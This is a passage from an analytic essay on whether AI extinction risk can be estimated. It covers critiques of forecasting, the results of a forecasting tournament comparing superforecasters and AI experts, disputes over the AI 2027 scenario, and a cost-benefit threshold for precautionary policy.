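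A tested theory can sometimes take the place of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computing power a machine would need to match a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider its assumptions much weaker than those behind the asteroid estimates, and it doesn't address whether humans would lose control of such a machine.

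A forecaster's past success is also a weak reason to trust their estimate of this risk, because skill at predicting elections isn't evidence of skill at predicting something as different as the arrival of aliens. Track records can also hardly show whether a forecaster can tell a small risk from a tiny one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that they give 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to be 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score.

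That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 questions would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. A forecasting tournament could ask 1,000 such questions, but it would only measure skill at predicting ordinary rare events, and the forecasters might not be as good at predicting the risk from AI.

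The spread of forecasts in the tournament supports Narayanan and Kapoor. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. If people who had studied the same arguments for months still differed by a factor of nearly 50, most of them must be badly wrong.

Their argument that the estimates are probably too high is weaker. They point out that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that a common scoring rule gives forecasters an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, which encourages them to err upwards. But they deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might aim too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That principle is reasonable for a government, but it doesn't help us find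 out how large the risk is. They also say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that anyone who thinks the risk can't be estimated should not be confident about what would raise it.

### Scoring the tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall. Individuals in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but did worse than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

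Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the average probability each gave to the actual results on three language-model tests (competition mathematics, exam questions and reading long passages) and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
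| Exam questions (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Reading test (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better every time. All four results probably had the same cause, since language models improved faster than expected. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1, but that assumes the four results were independent.

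The experts may also have been more inclined to expect rapid change of any kind. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, but the experts did so by more. The median expert predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about any of the long-term risks. People therefore can't use the tournament to argue that the superforecasters' 0.38% deserves more trust because superforecasters predict better, or that the experts' 3% does because they understood AI better. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence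 exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

Forecasters have since come to expect faster progress, though perhaps still not fast enough. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports predictions made in spring 2026 of the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The length was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies a doubling about every seven months. If the length instead doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR has since reported for tasks completed 50% of the time, it would reach about 7.5 hours by the end of the year.

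### What the disputants predicted

Pinker's record on AI progress is poor, at least as Alexander presents it. Pinker expressed doubts about larger models in 2019 and 2022, and in 2023 he observed that current AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He took such failures as signs of a lasting weakness, but models kept overcoming them. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can score him as the institute scored its forecasters. Critics of numerical estimates tend to overlook that they make such scoring possible.

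Alexander puts the chance of human extinction at 20–33% but, according to Pinker, gives no date for it. Pinker points out that this is higher than the chance a prediction market gives Marco Rubio of winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The two estimates differ in kind, because traders on that market will lose money in 2028 if they are wrong, while nobody could ever collect on a bet that humanity would die out.

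Pinker also notes that he was writing only about six weeks before 2027, the year in the title of AI 2027, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. But its authors called 2027 their *modal* year, the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, and said that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 15% chance and no other year more than 10% has 2027 as the mode, but still thinks human-level AI probably won't arrive that year. In the scenario, the AIs don't kill people until 2030. If 2027 passes without human-level AI, that should count against the authors, but only a little. They can fairly be blamed for choosing a title that is easy to read as a prediction.

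These records concern the pace of AI progress, and none of them bears directly on extinction.

### Deciding without a reliable number

AI Impacts replies to critics of its survey that nobody can avoid guessing, because every policy on a new technology is implicitly a bet on what it will do. Hickman (2024) adds, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that explicit probabilities let the public see who has been right about AI progress. Hickman works at the forecasting site Metaculus, so she has an interest in the matter, but the argument is sound. A government that rejects every estimate still has to decide whether companies may build superintelligence. If it lets them proceed without precautions because the figures are unreliable, it is usually acting as though the risk were close to zero.

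How accurate an estimate has to be depends on the decision. A precaution is worth its cost if

probability of disaster > cost / (share of the risk it removes × value of what would be lost)

Suppose a government values 8 billion lives at $1 million each and ignores future generations. A $10 billion research programme that removed one hundredth of the risk would be worthwhile if the risk were above about 0.01%. Every median from the tournament is well above that, so superforecasters and AI experts could support the programme without settling their disagreement. A slowdown of AI that cost $10 trillion and removed a tenth of the risk would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 1.25%, which is below the AI experts' median of 3% but above the superforecasters' 0.38%.

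Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore most persuasive about expensive measures, where the choice depends on which guess one believes. On cheaper measures they reach much the same conclusion as their opponents, since they recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. They also rightly warn against counting everyone who might ever live, because the potential loss would then be so large that even a tiny probability of it would justify almost any policy.

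The surveys do establish that informed people don't all consider the risk negligible. In 2023, even among researchers who thought AI more likely to turn out well than badly, nearly half gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. This matters to policy because, as Grace points out, people have often said that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which would be a strong reason for reassurance if it were true.

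An AI researcher's 10% estimate has less evidence behind it than an engineer's 10% failure rate. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Boeing could support that figure with tests and the records of millions of flights, while Hubinger has only his judgement about something that has never happened. Still, few passengers would board if the head of safety said the figure was only a guess because nobody knew how to calculate the risk.
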